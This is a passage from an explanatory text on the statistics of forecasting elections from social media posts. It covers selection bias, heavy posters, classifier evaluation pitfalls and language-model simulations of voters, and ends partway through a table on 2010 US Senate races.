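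In a tied race with 1% of voters in the data, a correlation as small as −0.005 means that about 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters answered, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The formula gives an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, so Trump would appear to have 47.5%.

A simple random sample with a standard error of 2.5 points needs only 400 people, because $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. That is the effective sample size of the 2.3 million responses. In general it is approximately

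$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.07 points, but the real error was 38 times as large. Meng uses the term Big Data Paradox for the way more biased data makes analysts surer of a wrong estimate.

Population size also matters, although it hardly affects the error of a random sample. If the correlation is the same everywhere, the error, measured in random-sample standard errors, grows with the square root of the population. A correlation of 0.005 could produce an error of about 18 standard errors in California, where 14 million people voted, and 6 in Oklahoma, where 1.4 million did. In the survey's unweighted answers, the usual 95% interval contained Trump's real share only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, the places with the fewest voters among those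 Clinton won easily.

The figure of 400 is an illustration, because it assumes that a correlation measured in one survey would hold in a pool of data many times larger. The confirmed voters were only about 0.03% of everyone who voted. At that coverage, a correlation of −0.005 means an error of about 15 points. An error that large is possible because Meng deliberately used unweighted answers. If Trump supporters had been equally underrepresented among the 2.3 million, the error would also have been 15 points, and the effective sample size about 11. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a correlation of about −0.003 for Trump voters in the same survey series in 2024, which is some evidence that the correlation persists between elections.

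### How accurate a set of posts would have to be

A researcher who knows the error can calculate the effective sample size without knowing $n$ or $N$, by dividing $\sigma^2$ by the square of the error.

| Error in an even race | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 2,500 |
| 2.5 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 25 |
| 20 points | 6 |

By this measure, the *Literary Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots were about as accurate as a random sample of six voters. They put Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote 19.6 points too low, which is about the typical error of a random sample that small. The random sample could err in either direction, but a second mailing to the same list would probably have erred in the same direction as the first.

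An online poll in August 2024 did no better. Elon Musk asked X users to choose between Trump and Kamala Harris, and 73% of the nearly 5.85 million votes were for Trump. Jones (2024), in *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, compared this with opinion polls showing a nearly even race and estimated the error at about 23 points. That makes the poll about as accurate as a random sample of five voters. The error is almost the same when measured against the election result, in which Trump won a little under 51% of the two-party vote.

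Jones calculated a data defect correlation of 0.90 for this poll by using 0.05, the size of a typical poll's margin of error, as the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no opinion in an even race is 0.5, which makes the correlation about 0.09. A value of 0.90 is impossible here because, if the voters in Musk's poll were 3.7% of the electorate, as Jones assumed, the correlation could not exceed 0.19 even if every one of them had chosen Trump. The same limit shows why small correlations matter. With 1% of an evenly split electorate in the data, the largest possible correlation is 0.10, so 0.005 is a twentieth of the maximum.

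Collecting every political post would not remove the bias. Pew's data for 2018–19 imply that about 9% of American adults tweeted about national politics at least once in the year. Even if a researcher found all of them, the correlation between being in the data and preferring a candidate would have to stay below about 0.006 to keep the error in an even race within one point. If the data covered half of America's eligible voters, which Meng puts at about 115 million people, a correlation of 0.05 would still leave an effective sample size of 400.

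### What unequal posting adds

So far each person in the data has counted once. A post-weighted average adds a further error because some people count many times. Let $w$ be the number of posts each user writes, and let $y$ be 1 if the user supports a candidate and 0 otherwise. The candidate's share among posts is $\overline{wy}/\overline{w}$. Since $\overline{wy}$ equals $\overline{w}\,\overline{y}$ plus the covariance of $w$ and $y$,

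$$\text{share among posts} = \text{share among users} + \frac{\text{Cov}(w,y)}{\overline{w}}$$

Rewriting the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations turns the added term into

$$r \times CV \times \sigma$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between how much users post and whether they support the candidate, and $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of posting, its standard deviation divided by its mean. $CV$ is zero if everyone posts the same amount. The algebra is the same as before, except that the number of posts replaces the yes or no for being in the data. Meng gives a general version that covers both cases.

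In the counts by Mustafaraj and colleagues for the Massachusetts Senate race, the average account wrote 4.2 tweets. If every account had written the average for its group in their table, the standard deviation would be 12.7 and the coefficient of variation 3.0. As with the Gini coefficient, the true value must be higher, because this calculation ignores differences within groups.

If users were evenly split and the correlation between tweeting and supporting one candidate were only 0.05, the added term would be 0.05 × 3.03 × 0.5, or 7.6 points. That candidate would have 57.6% of the tweets. The candidate's supporters would average 4.8 tweets each, and the opponent's would average 3.5.

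The most active accounts alone could produce nearly all of this. If 434 of the 574 most active accounts backed one candidate and everyone else split evenly, that candidate would have 50.3% of the users and 57.6% of the tweets.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, because no one recorded the opinions of all 56,165 account holders, but Pew's 2018 survey of Twitter users suggests that it is realistic. Tweets in that survey were concentrated enough to make the coefficient of variation at least 2.3. At that level, a correlation of 0.05 is enough to explain why weighting by tweets moved the answers about barriers to women by about 6 points. The 1-point change in the Democratic share needs a correlation of only about 0.01, so the same users can produce a large distortion on one question and almost none on another.

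Close-knit groups produce much larger correlations. In the earlier example of Greg's group and its 400 posts, 55% of the users support Hale but only 20% of all the posts do, so the correlation between posting and supporting her is −0.35.

The error from who posts and the error from how much they post can also work in opposite directions. In Pew's figures on strong views of Trump, the choice to use Twitter added 17 points to disapproval, and unequal tweeting subtracted 5. Counting each user once instead of each tweet would have removed the smaller error and made the estimate worse.

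User-weighting can also fail to remove the effect of heavy posting if the researcher starts from a sample of posts. In a random 1% of the Massachusetts tweets, someone who tweeted once has a 1% chance of appearing, and someone who tweeted 121 times has a 70% chance. Even after the researcher deleted duplicate users, the sample would contain roughly as many people from the 574 busiest accounts as from the 32,817 that tweeted once. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) corrected for this "activity bias" by drawing a random sample of tweets, identifying the accounts behind them, and then drawing 10,000 of those accounts with weights that cancelled frequent posters' advantage.

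### Concentration without bias

If posting and opinion are unrelated, the added term is 0 × 3.03 × 0.5 = 0. Concentration then makes the result less reliable but does not favour either candidate.

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula measures this loss. If the opinions are independent of one another, the variance of the post-weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$. For a simple random sample of $m$ people it is $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

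$$m = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

The 56,165 Massachusetts accounts carry the weight of at most 56,165/10.18, or about 5,500, equally weighted accounts. This raises the standard error of the average from 0.2 points to 0.7, which would matter little to a forecaster if it were the only error. The real number is lower, partly because accounts within each group differed and partly because people who retweet one another do not hold independent opinions.

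Kish's figure is also often called the effective sample size, which can cause confusion. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues explain in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) that it reflects only the extra variance from unequal weights, while Meng's version also includes selection bias. The two can differ by a factor of thousands. Posts from 56,165 accounts could have an effective sample size of 5,500 by Kish's formula and 25 by Meng's, if the people who posted differed from the electorate by 10 points.

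### The dispute over large COVID-19 surveys

Statisticians can use election results to measure the data defect correlation only once every few years. Vaccination gave them a better test because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published running counts of first doses that they could compare with surveys week by week. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with these counts between January and May 2021.

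The largest of the three surveys, run through Facebook by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, collected about 250,000 responses a week from randomly invited users who chose whether to answer. In May 2021, it overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 people per wave, was off by 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

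Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. It also weighted by education, race and party. The Facebook survey weighted by age and sex but not by education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. Weighting alone does not explain the gap, since the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and still had a large error.

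By April, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Kish's formula would have given an effective sample size of about 170,000, because the survey's weights were fairly even. The loss of accuracy came from a data defect correlation (the correlation between whether people responded and what the survey measured) of less than 0.01.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier draft of this analysis. They ran the Facebook survey and agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but they objected that the data defect correlation measures only how well a survey estimates a population average. They had designed theirs to detect sudden changes and compare places, which requires large samples in each county, and they argued that a steady bias does little harm to these uses. They concluded that no single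 number can show whether a survey suits every purpose.

Ranking the states by vaccination rate was one such purpose, and a random sample of 10 or 20 people could not do it. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of different sizes to see how many people it would take to rank the states as accurately as their survey did. Early in the year, when most states had similar rates, it took over 70,000 people. By summer it took 15,000 to 20,000.

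They also showed that the data defect correlation can rise even when everyone remains as willing to answer the survey as before. In their example, half the population is wary of vaccines. The wary half is half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. The survey's estimate is 18% when 15% of the population is vaccinated, and 72% when 60% is. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation grows too. A rising correlation therefore does not prove that a survey's recruitment is getting worse.

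Their last objection is that untrue answers can also produce a large correlation. If an interviewer drew a perfect random sample but frightened everyone into claiming to be vaccinated, the formula would give a large correlation even though the sample was random. A forecaster who solved for the correlation after an election also could not tell whether it came from missing voters or misread posts.

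The two sides agreed on some of these points. Meng had already written that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, and Bradley and colleagues noted that the correlation could change while people's willingness to respond stayed the same. The survey team accepted in *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* that smaller, more carefully constructed surveys would probably give more accurate estimates at any one time. The two sides still disagreed about whether the large survey could track change. Bradley and colleagues found that it exaggerated the speed of vaccination, since its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own example also exaggerates change, because the survey's figure rises by 1.2 points for every real point.

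In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that a Facebook survey in India overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. Its 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of 2,700 people, which used probability sampling, was also 14 points too high and about as informative as a random sample of nine, so probability sampling did not guarantee a good estimate either.

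Changes were easier to measure than levels. In a 2023 preprint of the same study, Yang and colleagues reported a median effective sample size of about 15 for the level of vaccination in the United States, and about 10,000 for the week-to-week change. The figure for the gap between men and women was about 2,000, although the survey understated the gap. When a similar bias affects two weeks or two groups, subtracting one estimate from the other removes much of it.

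These results fit those of Bradley and colleagues. The typical error in the weekly change was 0.7 points, which is small compared with the tens of percent of adults vaccinated within months. Repeated over the 14 weeks of the comparison, it adds up to about 10 points.

### When a steady bias is good enough

The defence of the Facebook survey also applies to election posts if the ratio between the two sides' posting rates stays the same and the forecaster wants only the change in support. Suppose Dorsey's supporters are always twice as likely to post as Hale's. If Dorsey's true support rises from 50% to 55%, his share of the people who post rises from 67% to 71%. That share overstates his support by about 16 points at both dates, but its 4-point rise is close to the true rise of 5 points.

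Turning that movement into a forecast requires a starting level from a poll or an earlier election, and the ratio has to stay constant from then until voting day. Törnberg's estimates showed that the ratio on X changed from 2020 to 2024.

Over a few weeks the ratio may be steadier, but the changes a forecaster wants to detect are also smaller. A drift of 0.7 points a week, which barely mattered for vaccination, could hide or imitate a real shift of two or three points in a month. Campaign events can also change who posts. If Hale does badly in a debate and the share of her supporters who post falls from 10% to 8%, while Dorsey's stays at 10%, her share of the people who post drops from 50% to 44%. Her support would appear to fall even if every voter still planned to vote the same way.

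Comparisons between places also require the bias to be about the same in each place. If posts overstate Dorsey's support by about 10 points in every county, a researcher can rank the counties correctly by his support but can name the wrong winner in any county he loses by less than 20 points.

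## What a model trained on posts learns

Forecasters often use a model rather than a plain average. The model learns a rule from past data and applies it to new posts. It can still reproduce the bias of the posts it learned from, because heavy posters wrote most of them. Their posts affect each kind of model at a different point.

### Counting mentions and averaging sentiment

The simplest model, which Tumasjan and colleagues used for the German parties, treats each candidate's share of mentions as a share of the vote. Someone who writes 200 posts naming a candidate adds 200 mentions, whether the posts praise or attack the candidate. In the earlier example, nine people besides Greg wrote one post each. Suppose five of those posts name Hale, three name Dorsey, and Ruth's names nobody, so Hale has 62.5% of the mentions. Each of Greg's 200 posts attacks Hale and praises Dorsey, so the model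 counts it as support for both. His posts far outnumber the other eight that name a candidate, and including them gives Hale 205 of 408 mentions, or 50.2%.

A sentiment model is meant to separate praise from attack. O'Connor and colleagues checked each tweet for words from a list of positive and negative words, then divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative tweets. A tweet with both kinds of word counted as both positive and negative. A search for "Hale" would therefore count 200 positive and 200 negative tweets from Greg alone, and her score would be close to 1 whatever the other nine people wrote.

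Heavy posters also multiply a model's mistakes. O'Connor and colleagues found many wrongly scored tweets when they read some by hand, and Gayo-Avello judged most sentiment classifiers of the time only slightly better than guessing. When a model misclassifies single posts by 200 different people, some of the mistakes cancel out. But if Greg often writes "Another triumph for Hale" sarcastically and the model scores it as praise, the same mistake recurs in every such post.

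### How a classifier weighs its authors

Researchers can instead train a classifier on posts that already have labels, such as the author's party. The model guesses each label, and a formula scores the error, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the model to make the average error, called the loss, as small as possible. If user $u$ wrote $n_u$ of the $M$ posts, and $\bar{e}_u$ is the average error on that user's posts, the loss is

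$$L_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_u n_u\,\bar{e}_u$$

A user with 120 posts, about the average for the busiest 1% of accounts in Massachusetts, contributes 120 times as much to the training loss as a user with one post and the same average error. That contribution shrinks as the model learns to label the heavy user's posts correctly, but by then the model has adapted to that person's vocabulary. If the average error were the same for everyone, the busiest 1% would account for 29.5% of the loss, the same as their share of the tweets.

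To give each user equal influence, a researcher can divide each post's error by the number of posts its author wrote. With $N$ users, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \bar{e}_u$$

The busiest 1% of accounts would then supply only 1% of the loss.

Whether each post or each user counts equally in training can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the training data contain 120 posts about the roads by Greg, who supports Dorsey, and one each from 30 Hale supporters. A model that uses only the word "roads" minimises the standard loss by matching the proportions in its data. If each post counts equally, it gives anyone who mentions roads an 80% chance of supporting Dorsey (120 of 150 posts). If each user counts equally, that chance is 3% (1 of 31 users).

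Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used real data to test the effect of heavy users. They took 22,265 arguments from the debating site Debate.org, written by 3,511 people who had stated their party, and trained classifiers to tell Republicans from Democrats. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On a scale from 0 to 100, random guessing between two equally common parties scores about 50.

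When the researchers limited each person to 10 arguments, a logistic regression classifier's score per argument fell from 61.5 to 57.2, while its score per person hardly changed (57.4 before and 57.8 after). GPT-4o, a language model that had no training on these labels, scored about the same with and without the limit, so heavy debaters were not simply easier to classify. The trained classifier had probably learned some of their habits, and those people counted many times in its score per argument. The limit also left it with fewer examples, which may explain part of the fall.

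### When the same authors are in the training and test data

Researchers test a classifier on labelled posts that they kept out of the training. If they divide posts at random, the same person can end up on both sides. With 80% of posts for training and 20% for testing, the chance that a user with $k$ posts appears in both sets is

$$1 - 0.8^k - 0.2^k$$

If posts are split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the chance that a user has posts in both sets is zero for a user with one post, 32% for two posts and 89% for ten. A user with 200 posts is practically certain to be in both. If all of that user's posts have the same label, the model can get the test posts right just by recognising the user's style. The measured accuracy is then a poor guide to how well the model will do on posts by strangers.

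Research on hate speech provides an extreme case. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) recovered 14,949 tweets from a popular dataset of tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither, and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. They calculated that a rule that only recognised those two users would have an F1 score of 87.

Two published models had scored 93 and 94 on this collection, but both had let test tweets influence the training. Correcting that lowered their scores to 73 and 80. When the researchers also kept each user's tweets out of one set if they appeared in the other, the scores fell to 44 and 35, and the models found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Two people had written most of the hateful examples, so part of this last drop came from poor training data rather than a fairer test. The researchers had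 also reduced the three labels to two, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

They then limited each user to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets by other people from another collection. On a third set of tweets, the two models' F1 scores for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, although they had trained on about half as many examples. Their overall scores rose less, from about 47 to 52 and 54, because the models now labelled many harmless tweets as hateful. The result still suggests that a model can learn more from 7,000 tweets by a wider range of people than from 15,000 tweets dominated by a few.

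The same problem affects political classifiers whenever the label belongs to the author or publisher. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), a study of news articles, notes that a classifier may learn to associate an outlet's style with an ideology. The researchers therefore removed author and outlet names, and built a second test in which each outlet's articles appear in either the training data or the test data, but not both. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports that many studies still split data by post, and cites research that found this inflated results by 5 to 10 percentage points in tasks that involve identifying authors.

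### How well classifiers read ordinary users

Separating authors is not enough if all of them are unusually political. Around 2012, several studies reported that classifiers could identify Twitter users' politics with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, pointed out that the test data consisted mostly of politicians and users who advertised their party. They built three sets of American users with different levels of political activity and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user.

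The politicians were governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. The active users stated their politics in their profiles. To find ordinary users, the researchers began with 10,000 people whose profiles did not mention a party. They selected tweets with political hashtags that both parties used about equally, and paid five people to judge each user's politics from up to 10 of these tweets. They kept only users whose politics at least three judges agreed on, about 3% of the 10,000.

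| Group | Users | Accuracy | Accuracy from always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Politically active users | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who mention politics | 262 | 68% | 60% |

For ordinary users, the classifier was only 8 points better than calling everyone a Democrat. The small number of examples may have contributed, though the classifier did well on politicians with not many more examples. More likely, ordinary Republicans and Democrats wrote more alike than politicians of the two parties did. The hashtag "#obamacare" was the fifth most common among politicians but ranked 4,113th among ordinary users. Training on one group and testing on another gave accuracies between 54% and 72%, and the politicians' most revealing features overlapped with those of ordinary users by only 9%.

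This skews even a forecast that counts each user once, because mistakes that are equally common in both directions push a group's apparent opinion towards an even split. If 60% of each group support Hale, 57% of active users and 54% of ordinary ones appear to support her, so the opinions of ordinary users have less effect on the result.

Cohen and Ruths' 68% probably also overstates accuracy across all users, since the test left out people who never mentioned politics. Most later tests have left them out too. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) reached an F1 score of 85 with 13 posts per person in Poland, but only for users whose likes clearly favoured one party. Its classifier was also worse at recognising supporters of parties with few supporters in its data.

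A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar text. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) trained BERT, a widely used language model, on one collection of political tweets. Its F1 score was 71.6 on other tweets from the same collection and 54.6 on average across other datasets. Some of those datasets contained podcasts or news rather than tweets, so the drop reflects a change in the kind of text as well as in the authors.

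Newer language models can infer political leanings from text that is not about politics. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 100 recent comments by each of about 2,000 Reddit users. When it combined the comments it was most confident about, its F1 score was 83 for political communities and 80 for non-political ones, much better than the older classifiers. Posts about religion, health or science revealed more about users' leanings than posts about sport or music.

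But the researchers chose these Reddit users because other members had upvoted their comments in a Republican or a Democratic forum, so they were not typical users. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts it was least confident about. A forecaster who keeps only confident predictions would get more accurate labels but would lose more of the people whose writing reveals little about their politics. Newer models may do better, but a test on committed partisans would not show how well they classify anyone else.

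### Regressions fitted to past polls

A forecaster can also leave the posts' bias in place and learn how to convert them into votes. A regression does this by fitting past polls or results to a line:

$$\text{forecast} = a + b \times \text{share in the posts}$$

In the earlier example, Dorsey's supporters were always twice as likely to post as Hale's. If Dorsey's support in past polls moved between 45% and 55%, his share of the people who posted moved between 62% and 71%. A line with $a = -25$ and $b = 1.12$ turns these shares back into the poll figures to within about half a point. The constant $a$ offsets the error in the posts, so the error isn't visible in the estimates.

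The formula fits well only while the posting rates stay the same. If Dorsey's supporters become only 1.8 times as likely to post as his opponent's, they make up 64% of the people who post in a tied race, and the formula forecasts 47% of the vote for him, a 6-point defeat. If both sides post equally often, it forecasts 31% in the same race. On X, posting changed by more than that between 2020 and 2024. Testing the formula on a few past weeks left out of the fit would not reveal this problem, because the mix of people posting in those weeks was the same.

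Heavy posters make the formula even more fragile if it uses shares of posts. In the earlier Massachusetts illustration, a candidate had 57.6% of the tweets only because most of the 574 busiest accounts backed him. If those accounts, only 1% of the total, stopped tweeting, his share would fall to 50%, and a regression with the slope above would estimate an 8.5-point loss of support even though no voter had changed their mind.

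When a model is fitted to polls, the posts may also add little. Gayo-Avello describes a forecast of the 2011 Irish election that was trained on polls for the same election but was less accurate than traditional polls, and he doubts that such a method has much point. A relationship found for one measure also may not hold for another. He notes that O'Connor and colleagues' sentiment scores moved with polls of presidential approval but not with polls of the 2008 election.

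### Whose opinions language models learn

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of public text. The loss adds up over words, so an author with a million words in the collection has about 1,000 times the influence of one with 1,000 words, and a lurker has none. The collection also includes books and news, so the vocal minority of one site supplies only part of it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes the writers of this text as a highly selected pool, since they write publicly and choose what to say.

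Developers then adjust the model, often using people's ratings of its answers. According to the review *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), this tends to make the answers blander and less varied than real attitudes. A pollster needs that variation, because if 60% of a group support Hale and the model chooses Hale for every simulated member, the group will appear unanimous.

Models still differ in their politics despite these influences. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the stated positions of 43 models with those of American legislators, Supreme Court justices and a representative sample of voters, and found a range of ideologies. Two forecasters could therefore get different answers to the same question by asking different models, even with no new data about voters.

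Researchers can test how well a model represents particular groups through silicon sampling, in which they prompt it to answer a survey as a person of a given age, sex, religion and so on. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study in Singapore that found the method more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports blind spots on questions involving gender, ethnicity and social norms. Differences in how much public text groups write could explain these gaps, but neither finding separates the effect of the training text from that of later adjustments to the model.

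### People simulated from their own words

A forecaster can also give a model new information about a particular person, whether or not that person's writing was in the training data. The best results come from people who have answered questions at length. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed a representative sample of 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 83% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again, compared with 74% when it knew only their demographics. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which built simulated people from real people's answers to more than 500 questions, reached 88% on the same kind of measure across 17 tasks.

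Personal answers also help a model reproduce the differences between people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* studied attitudes to retirement and found that simulated people built from real survey answers were more varied than those built from demographics alone. Only the answer-based ones reproduced effects that depended on three characteristics at once. The researchers had removed only the question being predicted, so the model may have drawn on answers to closely related ones.

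Posts are a weaker source because people choose what to write about. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. They compared these answers with the ones the models gave without posts, and with answers drawn at random from the general pattern in the population. Posts did not consistently improve accuracy, and adding more text did not steadily reduce errors. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the models often gave answers near the middle.

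When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's real trait scores instead of posts, its answers to the questions were fairly consistent with those scores, especially on extraversion and neuroticism. The difficulty therefore lay mostly in inferring people's traits from their posts, rather than in playing a role. Party preference may be easier to detect than personality, which this study measured, as it was for Lee and colleagues' partisans.

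*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used posts to simulate a poll of X users before the 2024 US presidential election. It collected recent tweets and gave each user's profile and tweets to GPT-4o, which chose the user's likely age, sex, income, past vote and current preference from fixed lists. This version of GPT-4o had finished training in October 2023, so its information about the campaign had to come from the tweets and the instructions.

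To limit the influence of heavy posters, Cerina could restrict each account to one simulated response in 30 days, so that 200 tweets from one account counted no more than a single tweet. One search covered all the candidates, because separate searches would have collected too many supporters of minor candidates. Other searches used trending topics to reach people who seldom discuss politics. The method still excluded anyone who had not given a location, and it could reach only people who had posted in the previous week.

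### Users who write very little

Most tests of these methods leave out the people who post least. Di Cursi and colleagues kept only users with at least 25 posts. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which predicts whether a comment will change someone's mind, used people with 15 to 19,583 earlier posts and comments. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) estimated the politics of volunteers who rate notes adding context to posts on X, but only for those with at least 30 ratings. These minimums make the estimates more reliable, but 43% of the users in Pew's data wrote fewer than five tweets in a year.

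The interviews in Park and colleagues' study averaged about 6,500 words per person. The median user in Pew's 2018 sample tweeted twice a month and, at 30 words a tweet, would need nine years to write as much.

Cerina found that people who tweeted about trending topics could be "totally enigmatic" about politics, so Cerina gave the model 40 of their recent tweets instead of the 20 used for political users. The instructions required an answer to every question, so when the tweets revealed nothing, the model had to guess from details such as the person's name, picture and location. One version of the instructions also included the last election's results in the person's state. Cerina warned that language models can rely on stereotypes that exaggerate the link between demographics and votes, and adjusted for this statistically.

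A model's guesses about users who don't reveal their politics can make them look as if they never change their minds. Suppose 70% of the users in a sample reveal nothing about their politics, and the model assigns them the last election's result, 55% for Hale. If her support among them has since fallen to 45%, the forecast will be 7 points too high even if the model is right about everyone else. The model might infer from their posts about religion or health which party they usually support, but not that they have decided to vote differently this time.

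## What happened when posts were used to forecast elections

Researchers have compared posts with election results since 2010. A forecast is stronger evidence if it was published before the vote, because someone who already knows the winner can, even unintentionally, choose the dates, keywords and parties that fit best. A steady bias distorts estimates of a level, such as a candidate's share of the vote, much more than estimates of a trend, such as a rise in support.

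Most of these studies report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the forecast and actual vote shares of the parties or candidates, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If a forecaster gives Hale 55% and Dorsey 45%, and they get 52% and 48%, the mean absolute error is 3 points.

### Germany, 2009

Tumasjan and colleagues collected 104,003 tweets from the weeks before the German federal election of 27 September 2009. About 70,000 of them named one of the six parties in parliament. Each party's share of the mentions differed from its share of the vote by 1.65 percentage points on average, and the parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes. They concluded that counting tweets "comes close to traditional election polls".

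Tumasjan and colleagues were surprised that counting mentions of parties on Twitter worked as a forecast, because 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages. A few people had also done most of the writing on a Canadian message board in an earlier election, and there the party that won an absolute majority of the vote had received only 27% of the mentions. Tumasjan and colleagues suggested that Twitter had so many participants that its messages as a whole were more representative.

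In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) repeated the count with their own collection of tweets. For the same six parties and dates, they found 178,825 mentions, 74% more than Tumasjan and colleagues had. The error was slightly smaller, at 1.51 points, so the original result did not depend on one dataset, although the Greens and the Left changed places.

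They then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which Tumasjan and colleagues had not searched for because it had no seats in parliament. The party had been founded three years earlier and had a large following on blogs, forums and Twitter.

| Party | Share of votes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 15.2% | 11.2% |
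| The Left | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Pirates | 2.1% | 34.8% |

Including the Pirates raised the error to more than 9 points. They had the most mentions but finished last. They received about 25 times as many mentions per vote as the Christian Democrats.

Pirate voters were the kind of people who used Twitter in 2009. Quack and Dobusch (2009), in *Pirate Parties Transnational Mobilization and German Elections*, reported that the party did best in university towns and big cities, winning up to 6% in some constituencies. Geist (2009), in *Pirate Party Success in German Election*, reported that it won 13% of the vote among men voting for the first time. But age, sex and location explain only part of the gap between the party's share of votes and its share of Twitter mentions. Even if everyone on Twitter had been a first-time male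 voter who named his own party once, the Pirates would have had 13% of the mentions rather than 35%. The rest must come from differences that demographics don't capture. Pirate supporters may have been more likely than demographically similar people to post about their party, and they may have posted more often. People who voted for other parties also wrote about the Pirates.

Leaving the Pirate Party out of the search may also explain why the heavy users did not seem to harm the forecast. If many of them were Pirate supporters, the search would have missed much of what they wrote.

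One defence of leaving the party out is that everyone knew it would not enter parliament, but Jungherr and colleagues replied that people probably knew this from opinion polls. A method that needs polls to decide which parties to count is not independent of them, and a forecaster would still need a rule for choosing parties at the next election.

The choice of dates mattered too. Tumasjan and colleagues stopped collecting on 19 September, eight days before the vote, and gave no reason. Leaving the Pirates out again, Jungherr and colleagues tried other periods:

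| Period in 2009 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |

The original dates gave the smallest error of all the periods the researchers tried. The error grew when they added the last eight days before the election or dropped the earlier weeks, whereas polls usually become more accurate as an election approaches. In the last three days of the original period, the Greens' share of mentions differed from their share of the vote by 6.5 points.

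Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2011) that the data and analyses supported their conclusions. Gayo-Avello was unconvinced, and wrote that they had toned down their claims by saying that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that forecasting was not their main finding. The first part of that criticism is a little unfair, since the 2010 paper had already suggested that tweets could complement polls. But that paper had also called Twitter a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment, and the Pirate result is strong evidence against that.

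### The United States, 2008 and 2010

Gayo-Avello himself tried to forecast the 2008 presidential race from tweets, both by counting mentions and by scoring tweets with lists of positive and negative words. The forecasts put Obama ahead in every state analysed, including Texas, where Obama actually got about 44% of the vote. Since Obama won the presidency, someone who checked only the national winner would have called the forecast a success.

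*A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reports that forecasts for those states had an error of 15.9 points when based on counting mentions and 13.1 points when based on scoring sentiment. Assuming each state would vote as it had in 2004 would have given an error of 5.9 points.

*How (Not) To Predict Elections* (2011), which he wrote with Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, applied both methods to six US Senate races from 2010. The tweets came from the days around the Massachusetts special election in January and from the last week before the November elections. The table shows whether each method picked the winner and its error in points.

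| Race | Counting mentions | Scoring sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | wrong, 6.3 | right, 1.2 |
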